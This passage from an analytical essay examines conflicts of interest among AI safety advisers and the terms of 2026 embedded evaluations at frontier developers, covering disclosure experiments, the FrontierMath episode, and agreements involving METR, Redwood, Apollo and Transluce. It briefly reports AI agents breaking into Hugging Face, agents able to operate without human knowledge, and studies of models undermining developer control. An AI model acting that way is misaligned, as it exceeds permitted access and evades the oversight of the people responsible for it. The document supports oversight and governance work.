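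A broader definition that included internships, past jobs and support during graduate school raised the shares to 84% of all professors and 97% of those who had written about ethics. This definition puts a student internship from twenty years ago in the same category as a large current grant. Abdalla and Abdalla thought that repeated, pleasant contact with a company's way of thinking could influence people gradually, but they did not claim that such an old tie would consciously bias anyone.

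The study is now mainly of historical interest, because it covered publications only up to April 2020. The four universities were also unusually prestigious, and funding information was missing for 118 professors. The figures do not show that companies singled out ethicists, because the share of AI professors with direct company funding was also 58% (48 of the 83 whose funding was known). Technology companies may simply have funded AI research of every kind.

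In a more recent study of a neighbouring field, Bak-Coleman and colleagues examined 295 papers on social media in leading journals. They found recent company ties behind 49% of the papers, through funding, employment or joint work. Only 21% of the 1,210 authors had such a tie, but those who published most often in these journals usually did. 7% of authors had worked with more than one company, and the top 10% accounted for 79% of all the years of company funding and collaboration.

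The study also suggests that bias may affect which questions people ask more than how they answer them. Papers with company ties were unusually common in research on why users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how the platforms work. The companies may have steered researchers towards users' behaviour or funded people who already studied it, but the study does not show which. Checking an AI adviser's answers one by one would not reveal this kind of bias.

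### When several experts make the same mistake

Shared advisers create another problem, even if none of them favours a company. People consult several experts partly because one expert's mistakes may offset another's. This works poorly if the experts tend to make the same mistakes.

A standard formula measures the loss. Suppose *n* experts are equally accurate and the average correlation between their errors is *r*, where 0 means that their errors are unrelated and 1 means that they are identical. If the variance of one expert's error is *v*, the variance of the error in their average opinion is *v*(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *k* fully independent experts would have a variance of *v*/*k*. Setting the two equal gives the equivalent number of independent experts:

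*k* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Nine experts with a correlation of 0.2 are worth about 3.5 independent ones. At 0.4 they are worth about 2.1, and at 0.8 only 1.2. Hiring more of the same kind of expert soon adds little, because the number of independent experts they are worth can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation. With a correlation of 0.4, even a thousand experts would be worth fewer than 2.5 independent ones.

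A lecture on Coursera credits the analysis to Bob Clemen and Bob Winkler, who published it in 1985. The lecturer says opinions become correlated when people discuss a question together, have the same friends or trained in the same way. Many AI safety researchers fit that description whether or not a company pays them. The lecturer also mentions research in which people failed to adjust properly for correlated opinions even when told exactly how strong the correlation was. A legislator who hears the same view from nine experts will probably give their agreement too much weight.

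Developers and governments can make this worse by consulting the same few people. Suppose five developers and four governments each ask an outside expert whether a particular test would reveal that a model is deceiving its users, and all nine hear yes. If the answers came from nine different experts whose errors had a correlation of 0.2, they would be worth about 3.5 independent opinions. If they came from only three such experts, they would be worth about 2.1. If those three had all learned the method from the same teacher, the number could be close to one.

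Something like this could have happened in Britain in 2023, when Christiano had ties to the government's taskforce, Anthropic's Trust and the Alignment Research Center. If all three bodies had endorsed the same method, an observer might have mistaken what was largely one opinion for three.

The formula counts errors, so experts do no harm by agreeing when they have all understood the evidence correctly. Nobody has a reliable figure for *r* among AI safety advisers, and it would be hard to estimate because the most important predictions concern disasters that have not happened. The examples show how quickly the value of extra opinions can fall, but not how far it has fallen in practice.

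Removing company ties would do little about this, but choosing different kinds of expert would help. Take nine experts whose errors have a correlation of 0.4. A tenth expert of the same kind adds only 0.03 to the equivalent number of independent experts. An equally accurate outsider whose errors are unrelated to theirs adds a full 1, if the decision-maker gives her opinion enough weight. Even if the variance of her errors were twice as large, she would add 0.5. A government could therefore benefit from a specialist in aviation safety or financial auditing who knows less about AI than the usual advisers. It should also collect each expert's opinion in writing before they meet, because discussion makes their errors more alike.

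## Does disclosing a tie repair trust?

Even a government that consults a wider range of experts will hear from many people with company ties, and it will usually ask them to declare those ties. In *The Limits of Transparency*, Loewenstein, Cain and Sah call disclosure the one constant among the many policies on conflicts of interest. Supporters hope it will let the audience discount the advice, deter some people from taking on a conflict, and leave a record that others can check later. Experiments cast doubt mainly on the first hope, because audiences are bad at discounting advice and advisers can respond to disclosure by exaggerating more.

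### The coin-jar experiment

The best-known experiment is by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Cain's doctoral dissertation of the same name gives the full results. The researchers divided 147 students into estimators and advisers. Estimators had to guess the value of six jars of coins after seeing each for about ten seconds from three feet away. Advisers could examine each jar closely, knew that it held between $10 and $30, and gave an estimator a suggested value in writing.

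The jars held $18.16 on average, and estimators earned up to $5 for guessing a jar's value accurately. In one group, advisers earned money on the same terms. In the other two, advisers earned more the further the estimator's guess rose above the true value, up to $5.50 for a guess more than $5 too high. In one of these groups, a note in large bold type directly under the adviser's suggestion disclosed the conflict.

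| Average result | Adviser rewarded for accuracy | Adviser rewarded for high guesses, not disclosed | Adviser rewarded for high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Suggestion minus adviser's private estimate | $0.82 | $3.32 | $7.10 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
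| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisers exaggerated more than twice as much when the note disclosed their conflict. The gap between the advice and estimators' guesses grew by about $2.50, which suggests that estimators became more suspicious, though chance could explain that increase. But the advice rose by $4, and the average error grew by 30%. With disclosure, estimators earned less and advisers earned more, although both differences narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

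Cain offers two explanations for the advisers' behaviour. An adviser who expects the audience to discount her advice may exaggerate to compensate. She may also feel less guilty about misleading people who have been warned, an effect called moral licensing. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore later ran separate studies of these mechanisms in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011).

One flaw in the experiment is that the students generally undervalued the jars. A biased suggestion could therefore be closer to the truth than an honest one, which helps explain why the undisclosed conflict did not make guesses less accurate. With disclosure, the average guess was two cents below the average true value, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out. Cain therefore also compared the guesses with the private estimates of advisers who were rewarded for accuracy. On that measure, the average error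 was $3.41 with honest advisers, $4.52 with an undisclosed conflict and $6.20 with a disclosed one. Disclosure made guesses less accurate on both measures, but the claim that estimators discounted the advice too little depends on the comparison with advisers' private estimates.

### Later experiments

A follow-up in the same dissertation avoided this flaw by using house prices, which people judged more accurately. Each of the 261 participants kept the same partner for four rounds, and advisers with a conflict had to write out the disclosure by hand. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly, which tended to make their estimates more accurate. But advisers again inflated their suggestions most when they had disclosed the conflict. Cain reports similar effects on earnings.

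People also find it hard to ignore a number once they have seen it. Cain and a colleague asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after showing them a figure that was 50% too high or too low. Some students read that the figure's source wanted a high answer, and others read only that the source might have wanted to influence them. Neither warning made a significant difference. A legislator may have similar trouble ignoring an adviser's estimate that the chance of a disaster is one in a thousand, even if she knows that he works for a developer.

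Disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. Sunita Sah and colleagues reported in 2013 that it often increased the pressure to comply even when it reduced trust. Cain suggests that people feel obliged to satisfy an adviser's interest once everyone knows about it. The pressure is probably strongest when a patient has to answer a doctor face to face. A legislator can usually decide later, without the adviser in the room, and a clerk could read out the declaration in the adviser's place.

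In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy tested whether competition or the fear of a bad reputation would keep advisers honest. They ran a version of the coin-jar task in a market where advisers had reputations to protect. They concluded that mandatory disclosure can still make the problem worse, and that it may be unnecessary if advisers compete for clients. The second finding gives little reassurance about AI, because the developer chooses the adviser and the public cannot switch to another one.

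Laboratory results are mixed. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, report that some experiments suggest feedback, sanctions and professional norms reduce the harmful effects. But Cain and Banker argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Most AI safety advisers presumably believe what they say, so their audiences will rarely get such a clear signal.

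These experiments do not make secrecy a better policy. The students gave anonymous advice about a number that nobody would discuss again, whereas a safety adviser signs her name to arguments that her colleagues can attack, and gross exaggeration could ruin her reputation. The experiments also tested disclosure only to the person receiving the advice. Under MIT's policy, researchers disclose their interests to the university, which can require them to give up an interest or change how they do the research. The university can therefore address a conflict without having to guess how much it biases their work.

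Disclosure can deter only ties that people are free to refuse. Hendrycks gave up his Gray Swan stake after the press reported it, but disclosing that he knew its founders could not have removed that tie. Cain also warns that people may rearrange their affairs to avoid triggering a disclosure rule, even if doing so has drawbacks. A rule that covered only paid posts would encourage companies to offer unpaid posts with valuable access.

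### FrontierMath and the late disclosure of OpenAI's role

Epoch AI is a non-profit that publishes research on trends in AI, and journalists and governments use it as a neutral source. In November 2024 it announced FrontierMath, a benchmark that compares AI models on very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch paid mathematicians to write the problems and told them to keep the material out of emails and shared editing software to prevent leaks. The first version of the FrontierMath paper did not mention OpenAI.

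On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it had scored 25% on FrontierMath, where earlier models had managed about 2%. Epoch posted a new version of its paper the same day, thanking OpenAI for its support but not explaining that OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions. That came out in January, after an Epoch employee replied to a critical post online, and by 21 January Meyer (2025) had covered it in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*.

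Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* then set out the terms. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. Epoch could test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but could not share the questions and answers with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Epoch also needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement publicly. It asked before the November announcement but received permission only shortly before OpenAI announced o3.

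Epoch acknowledges that, even under the contract, it could have told the mathematicians that an AI company was sponsoring their work. It told some of them, without naming the company. OpenAI and Epoch's managers knew about the arrangement from the start, but many of the mathematicians learned of it only after they had finished writing the problems, when it was too late to refuse to help OpenAI.

The access mattered because OpenAI, unlike its competitors, could have used the problems to compare experimental models and keep the most promising ones, even without training on them. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems, but outsiders could not check this. Epoch's lead mathematician thought the 25% score was genuine but said Epoch had not yet verified it. Readers in December could not judge how much to discount the score, because they knew at most that OpenAI had supported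 the benchmark.

After the facts became public, an Epoch employee described a set of problems that OpenAI had not seen, which would allow an independent test. Other statements soon revealed that the set was unfinished. Epoch later said the set would contain 50 problems, and that OpenAI would receive the questions but not the solutions. It also promised to tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they started work, and to publish such arrangements without being asked.

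Epoch AI's *Funders* page now lists work for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic by year, including an audit of FrontierMath's data for OpenAI in 2026. This is an improvement, but the page gives amounts for most donations and none for company work, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI supplied 1% of Epoch's income or 30%. Epoch may also leave out contracts worth less than $30,000. It discloses that it invests in semiconductor and AI stocks but doesn't name the companies, which could matter to someone reading its comparison of two developers' models.

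### What a useful declaration contains

OpenAI allowed its tie to FrontierMath to be disclosed around the time it had a good score to announce. The most important lesson from this case is that an adviser should get the right to disclose a tie before signing the contract that creates it, because afterwards the company can decide when the public finds out.

A declaration also has to be specific, since the vague warning in the population experiment did not help anybody. It should name the adviser's clients and give her pay, her shares and when each post ends. It should also describe what she must keep secret, whether she can publish her findings without the company's consent, and which decisions she has stayed out of. Suppose the adviser to Alder, the invented developer, had to make such a declaration before she testified for the testing bill. She might write:

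> I have advised Alder on safety since March 2025, and my contract ends in March 2027. I advise no other developer. Alder pays me ten dollars a year and gives me early access to its models, which I use in my own research. Neither I nor anyone in my household owns shares in an AI company. I cannot publish Alder's internal test results without its consent, and I know of unpublished results that are relevant to this bill. The bill would cost Alder less than its rivals. I have taken no part in Alder's lobbying on it.

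The committee would learn the most from her admission that she knows of relevant results she cannot discuss, because it could then ask Alder for them. Her confidentiality agreement might forbid even that admission, so she would have to negotiate an exception at the start. The committee would learn the least from the statement about pay, which is what most people would look for.

Every adviser should answer the same questions, even when the answer is "none". Farina and Leccese (2025), in *Hiding a Flaw?*, describe earlier experiments in which people often withheld unfavourable information and their audiences were too optimistic about what had been withheld. If an adviser writes her own declaration, readers may not notice that it omits her duty of confidentiality. They are more likely to notice an empty box on a standard form.

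Such a form would go further than AEF-1's disclosure clause, but a complete declaration reveals a good deal about a person's finances and household, and some experts would rather decline an unpaid role than publish one. A committee could reduce this problem by accepting ranges instead of exact sums and by letting only a reviewer see private details that the public does not need.

### What advisers and advisory bodies declare

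Hendrycks publicly disclosed his clients, his pay and his lack of equity, which answered most questions about money. A listener would also have needed to know what he had agreed to keep secret and whether he could criticise xAI to judge his praise of its safety work. Karnofsky had a harder conflict through his marriage, and his account of it was more informative, though it left out the value of his wife's shares.

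The large international bodies publish less about each person. Bengio leads the *International AI Safety Report*, a research review that more than 100 experts help prepare. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which set the project's principles, requires reports to be transparent about "the interests of those contributing to outputs". The second edition of the review, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), gives an affiliation for each writer and senior adviser, but its table of contents lists no declaration of interests.

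Listing affiliations is a poor substitute for disclosing ties. From affiliations alone, a reader learns that Bengio belongs to Mila but not that Google has funded it, and that one of the writers works for Apollo Research but not that developers pay Apollo for evaluations. The report names about 70 informal reviewers without affiliations, including Hendrycks, who was advising xAI and Scale AI in late 2025, and Cuéllar, who became an Anthropic trustee the month before publication. Cuéllar may have commented before taking that post, and neither man necessarily had much influence, because the writing team had full control of the text. The ties of reviewers from OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies are easier to judge, because the report lists these reviewers under their companies' names.

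The United Nations' scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs, has a similar gap. The UN describes the panel's 40 members as independent of any government, company or institution, but Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, found no declarations of individual members' interests in the panel's first report. The report named its funders, the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, but not how much each gave or on what conditions. Tucker and colleagues do not claim that anyone has captured the panel. They also disclose that Dignum sat on the body that recommended creating it, which is the kind of specific statement they want from panel members.

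Older scientific bodies offer several models for handling declarations of interest. According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses members' interests before meetings and in reports. Members of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change declare theirs confidentially to a standing committee. The public database suits AI better than confidential declarations, because outsiders have little reason yet to trust a committee they cannot see. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to have both published declarations and a committee that applies rules on recusal, so that readers would not have to decide for themselves how much to discount each member's advice.

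## Can outside assessors publish unwelcome findings? The agreements of 2026

An assessor's freedom to publish findings the company dislikes depends on her contract and on how much she needs the company's goodwill. A declaration of interests lists what might bias her but doesn't show whether she had that freedom. In 2026 evaluators began to work inside frontier developers, and several described their terms in unusual detail. They published unwelcome conclusions but often left out some of the evidence they had seen, and some admitted holding back to protect their relationship with the company.

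### METR's report on four developers

In February and March 2026 METR assessed the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used inside their own businesses. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and supplied non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public details METR could disclose. METR then released a public report on all four companies in May.

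According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the companies had no right to approve the public text, whereas some earlier agreements had required METR to submit its reports for approval. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made only minor edits in response. METR's conclusion, which a company would not advertise, was that the agents could plausibly start operating without human knowledge or permission, though only on a small scale.

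The companies could still limit what the public learned, because any of them could leave the pilot without public notice until it had approved the release of its information. A company could have read a damaging private report and withdrawn, and the public would never have known that it took part. All four named companies stayed, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth left, and a company with bad results would have had the most reason to leave.

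Companies could also remove or anonymise non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a removal only if it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that this judgement was subjective. Some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without a note.

METR said that its work depends on good relations with companies, and that this affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions. It gave the silent exit as an example, and said it had set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

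The omission of a weak and marginal claim is the least worrying, because most careful authors would have dropped it anyway. The missing comparisons matter more, because a legislator or customer would want to know which developer takes the least care. METR takes no fees from developers, so fees cannot explain its restraint, which supports the strict view that dependence on access is enough to affect what an evaluator publishes. But METR told readers about its concessions, which an evaluator that simply spoke for the companies would be very unlikely to do.

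### Two assessments inside OpenAI

One METR employee had also spent three weeks at Anthropic that March, testing the company's system for monitoring its agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) calls this the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems. The second followed in the summer. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company let METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigate on its premises.

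The researchers planned to spend two days there. According to Reuters, the investigation took six days over three visits, and they received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Had they kept to the original plan, their record would have been much less complete. The gaps may have been an oversight, but outsiders who can see only what the company hands over cannot easily tell an oversight from concealment.

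The investigators also could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data, as Charnock and colleagues note. The three investigators had so much material to read that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that these agents had much worse judgement than human researchers, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

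OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report, which came out in August. METR and Redwood also revised its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after hearing OpenAI's comments. They said that nothing else important to their conclusions was missing, stood by their findings and praised the access OpenAI had eventually given them. But they also said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this worry had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

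METR and Redwood faced a dilemma close to that of an adviser who stays quiet about one problem because she hopes to fix others later. They had a public-spirited reason for restraint, since a developer that regretted inviting them might investigate its next incident alone. But they still softened the report to some degree, and changes of emphasis are harder for readers to detect than redactions, which at least show that something is missing.

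The two organisations ran a separate pilot at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, on the company's system for monitoring its agents. Each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. On site, OpenAI employees accompanied the researchers, who used devices that never left the building.

The publication terms for METR and Redwood's pilot review of OpenAI's AI monitoring system were stricter than those for the Hugging Face report. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had done so. The evaluators said they expected more transparency in future.

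The summary appeared on 22 October, about ten weeks after the pilot ended, and described several flaws. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its live safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. The terms therefore allowed METR and Redwood to publish bad news but prevented readers from judging how much worse the full report was.

### The September promises and the open letter

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to hosting embedded evaluators. He said they should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control" by the developer. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give outside evaluators employee-level access too. Within days, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence".

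Evaluators soon published an open letter with minimum conditions of their own. More than 100 researchers had signed it by 18 September, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, and Reuters later counted more than 200. The signatories asked for independent control of findings, broad access to the companies and protection from retaliation. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists three further conditions about the evaluators' own ties to developers.

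Letting assessors control their findings was the easiest condition for the companies to accept, because both chief executives had already endorsed something similar. The difficulty is deciding what counts as a finding. An evaluator may be allowed to write that a safeguard is inadequate but not to publish the test results that persuaded her.

The condition on access accompanied Altman's and Amodei's promises. An evaluator who has to request each item can ask only for things she knows about, while an employee can usually look through documents and ask colleagues questions without deciding in advance exactly what she needs.

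Protection from retaliation matters because a developer could let an evaluator publish a harsh report in full and then never invite the evaluator back. A contract can stop the developer from ending the current assessment early, but requiring the developer to arrange another is much harder.

The letter said that frontier developers should not own or govern an evaluator, and that evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with developers. The second requirement would exclude a consulting firm that earned large sums from selling a developer's models, even if its evaluation team worked separately. The letter also said that no payment or reward should depend on the findings. AEF-1 and the new state laws contain similar rules.

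OpenAI published its own principles on 22 September. It wanted companies and assessors to agree on scope and access before testing, and to disclose methods and conflicts of interest. Assessors would control their findings, while the company could protect sensitive information. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the principles also allowed time to fix problems before publication. Any such delay needs a deadline. It is sensible if a finding would help attackers, but harder to justify if the finding is that managers ignored a warning.

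The White House Accord, signed a week later, included independent evaluation among its four safety measures, but the one-page document did not explain how to conduct the evaluations. A developer could therefore satisfy it with a reviewer who met almost none of the open letter's conditions.

### Anthropic's choice of Faculty

On 18 September, the day the open letter first received publicity, Anthropic announced that its first embedded evaluator would be Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture. Faculty would test Anthropic's models and their safeguards from inside Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's, and Anthropic and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.

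Accenture already had a joint business with Anthropic, and it makes money by helping companies and governments adopt AI, so it would probably fail the letter's condition on other commercial business. If Faculty found that a Claude model was unsafe to deploy, Accenture's consultants could lose sales.

Anthropic presented Accenture's commercial experience as a strength, because the firm knows how large organisations use AI in practice. It said the work was too important and urgent to wait for a better payment arrangement, but that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources". Since no such pool existed, urgency explains why Anthropic paid for the work, but not why it started with a business partner.

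Accenture's size gives it some advantages as an evaluator. It can hire many people quickly, and losing one client would hurt it less than it would hurt a small non-profit. The arrangement also isn't exclusive. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership* reports that Accenture will do similar work for other developers and that Anthropic promised to name more evaluators within weeks.

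Anthropic was already talking to METR about METR taking part at its own expense. That would avoid a fee, but critics including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. Those personal ties may well affect its judgement, but METR has a much smaller financial interest in Anthropic's success than Accenture does.

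### The October talks on editorial control

As late as 5 October, three weeks after the pledges, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. This was more control than their chief executives had suggested. The companies feared that reports would reveal trade secrets. By 8 October, Anthropic appeared to have shifted its position in talks with some evaluators, according to one person.

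Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while those firms learned how its models worked.

Anthropic could correct a newcomer's mistakes with only a right to comment. A right of approval also lets it block an accurate report. If Anthropic counts Faculty as a new firm, the company's first embedded evaluator would need its permission to publish, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. The rule also gives new evaluators a reason to be agreeable, because they would have to earn their editorial freedom from the company they were judging.

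OpenAI said it did not want to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. But it had made at least one exception that summer, when METR and Redwood worked under terms that prevented them from independently disclosing redactions.

A narrow right to redact is much less dangerous than a right of approval, because the evaluator can always publish something. The difference shrinks if the company can call almost anything confidential. Reuters saw one contract that barred an evaluation firm from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Such clauses are normal in business, but nearly everything an embedded evaluator sees is confidential. A person familiar with past assessments said that the secrets companies most want to protect can overlap with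 the information needed to judge a model's risks.

Rumman Chowdhury, who runs an evaluation company and co-wrote the proposal for a central fund, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". She has an interest in a system that would assign work to more firms, but METR's account of its own restraint supports her claim. Kalkar and colleagues argue that developers control the terms whether they pay for an evaluation or only agree to one.

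### A bar on working inside two developers

The talks also covered ways to stop evaluators from carrying secrets to a competitor. One was to have a company employee watch embedded teams at work, which would protect documents, but staff might speak less freely with a colleague in the room. Another was to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

The companies have a good reason to want this. An evaluator who sees one developer's training methods and then a rival's could pass on a valuable idea without meaning to. For example, the rival might infer it from the questions she asks.

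The burden the bar imposes depends on whether it applies to individuals or to whole organisations. Accenture's plan to work for several developers suggests that Anthropic would accept a bar that applied only to individuals. A larger evaluator could then send a separate team to each developer. If each developer needed a team of six for four months, as in Apollo's later agreement with OpenAI, covering five developers at once would take 30 people. A small evaluator with one team would need 20 months to cover all five, and its first findings would be badly out of date by the time it finished.

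A bar on organisations would do more damage. If METR's work for its report on four developers had been embedded, such a rule would have prevented the report. Evaluators would depend more on each client and lose the chance to compare clients' precautions. METR chose not to make such comparisons prominent in May, but it could at least use them to decide which weaknesses to look for.

The best compromise is probably to apply the bar only to individuals and let an evaluator's senior staff compare conclusions after removing technical secrets. Charnock and colleagues suggest other protections, such as physical separation from unrelated work, limits on taking information off site and cooling-off periods. Cooling-off periods would further reduce the number of people available, so they should be short and apply only to those who saw the most valuable secrets.

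### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators also rely on employees to tell them where to look. This made OpenAI's dismissal of Balesni, Korbak and Wang in early October more alarming to outsiders, whatever the reason for it. Two of the three believe the cause was contact with evaluators, while OpenAI maintains it was a breach of policy on sensitive information.

All three had been closely involved with METR's work on the Hugging Face incident, according to Mowshowitz. Balesni has also described the company's negotiations with outside assessors during the week he left. He saw them bargaining over small improvements in access. He wrote that when he asked colleagues why this was necessary, since Altman had already promised employee-like access, nobody had a good answer.

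OpenAI's and the researchers' accounts could both be partly true, since an employee could break a policy on sensitive information by telling an evaluator too much. The three researchers have a grievance against OpenAI, and the company has a reputation to protect. A written rule on what staff can tell embedded evaluators would protect both sides better than a general confidentiality policy.

### OpenAI's four November agreements

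On 16 November OpenAI announced its first phase of embedded assessments, with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked the assessments to its commitments under the White House Accord. The scope and terms differed considerably among the four.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months inside OpenAI, studying whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. The team's access covers agreed claims, models and periods. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI can withhold information because of security risks, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to hide data merely because it is unfavourable.

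Apollo can interview only employees OpenAI has authorised, though it can suggest names. If anyone else approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish information from a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently.

Suppose an employee tells Apollo that managers overruled a safety warning. Apollo could look for a written record, but if it found none, it would need OpenAI's confirmation to publish the claim. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could tell readers about the refusal and how it limited the conclusions. The rule protects the company from rumours and lets readers know that something is missing. But the employee would have to speak to an assessor whose follow-up questions might identify her, soon after OpenAI had dismissed three colleagues.

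Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, agreed to a shorter pilot to examine whether OpenAI's own tests detect problems such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the laboratory takes no payment, although OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI must approve each member of the team. Transluce can request more access during the pilot, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it, but Transluce will publish what it requested and what OpenAI refused. OpenAI therefore has more reason to grant requests than it would if they stayed private.

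The most serious restriction is that Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, and one purpose of embedded assessment is to examine risks that arise before release. A bad result on that model would go to OpenAI and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings. The committee can press OpenAI to act, but the public would not know about the result.

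METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest training run to date using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged that the scope was narrower than METR had proposed. They had not yet agreed on the scope of a second assessment, on monitoring. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, reported that METR had called in October for employee-like access to code and infrastructure.

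Goodfire's role is closer to consulting. Its researchers will use their own tools to study what happens inside models and help OpenAI find and fix problems during training. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff, though Goodfire will also publish some of them. Mowshowitz relays a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Turning down so much money is a sign of independence, but Goodfire's owners know that OpenAI might make another offer. Goodfire would also face a self-review threat if it later had to judge whether its own fixes worked.

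Apollo and Transluce described their terms most fully, and the table compares these with the terms of the earlier assessments.

| Assessment | Time | Access | Redaction | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on four developers | Four weeks, February to March | Internal models and non-public information | Companies could remove non-public details; METR noted only removals it thought highly relevant | Public report without company approval |
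| METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face incident | Six days over three visits | Transcripts, but not the model involved | OpenAI removed non-public information | Public report, edited after OpenAI's comments |
| METR and Redwood on OpenAI's monitoring | Three weeks, July to August | Code, documents and some staff | OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators could not independently disclose it | Broad summary of a 61-page report |
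| Apollo at OpenAI | Four months | Agreed models, periods and claims; authorised staff | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because it is unfavourable | Two reports that can explain their own limits |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December | A handful of models; selected tests and documents | Intellectual property and other non-public information | One report, with no results on internal-only models |

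The November agreements are better on redaction than the monitoring pilot. Apollo and Transluce can both tell readers if redacted material affected their conclusions. Charnock and colleagues recommend a similar arrangement, in which the developer has a narrow right to redact and the evaluator has editorial control.

The agreements fall well short on access and time. Charnock and colleagues want continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least quarterly. They also want developers to give a specific reason whenever they refuse a request. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to staff and that none could read the company's internal messages (Head Topics, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be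 enough*, 2026).

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It added that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Starting small is reasonable for a new kind of work, and Transluce and OpenAI already plan a broader assessment in early 2027. But Altman promised employee-level access without mentioning a trial period, and the three dismissed researchers regard the November terms as a retreat from that promise.

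Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that OpenAI had invited them voluntarily. But he pointed out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was one of the main reasons Amodei gave for embedding evaluators. Even an assessor with complete editorial freedom cannot publish unwelcome findings on questions outside its agreed scope.

Transluce's six weeks extend into mid-January 2027, and Apollo's four months last until at least mid-March. Transluce's list of refused requests will probably be the first public record of what OpenAI would not let an embedded assessor see.
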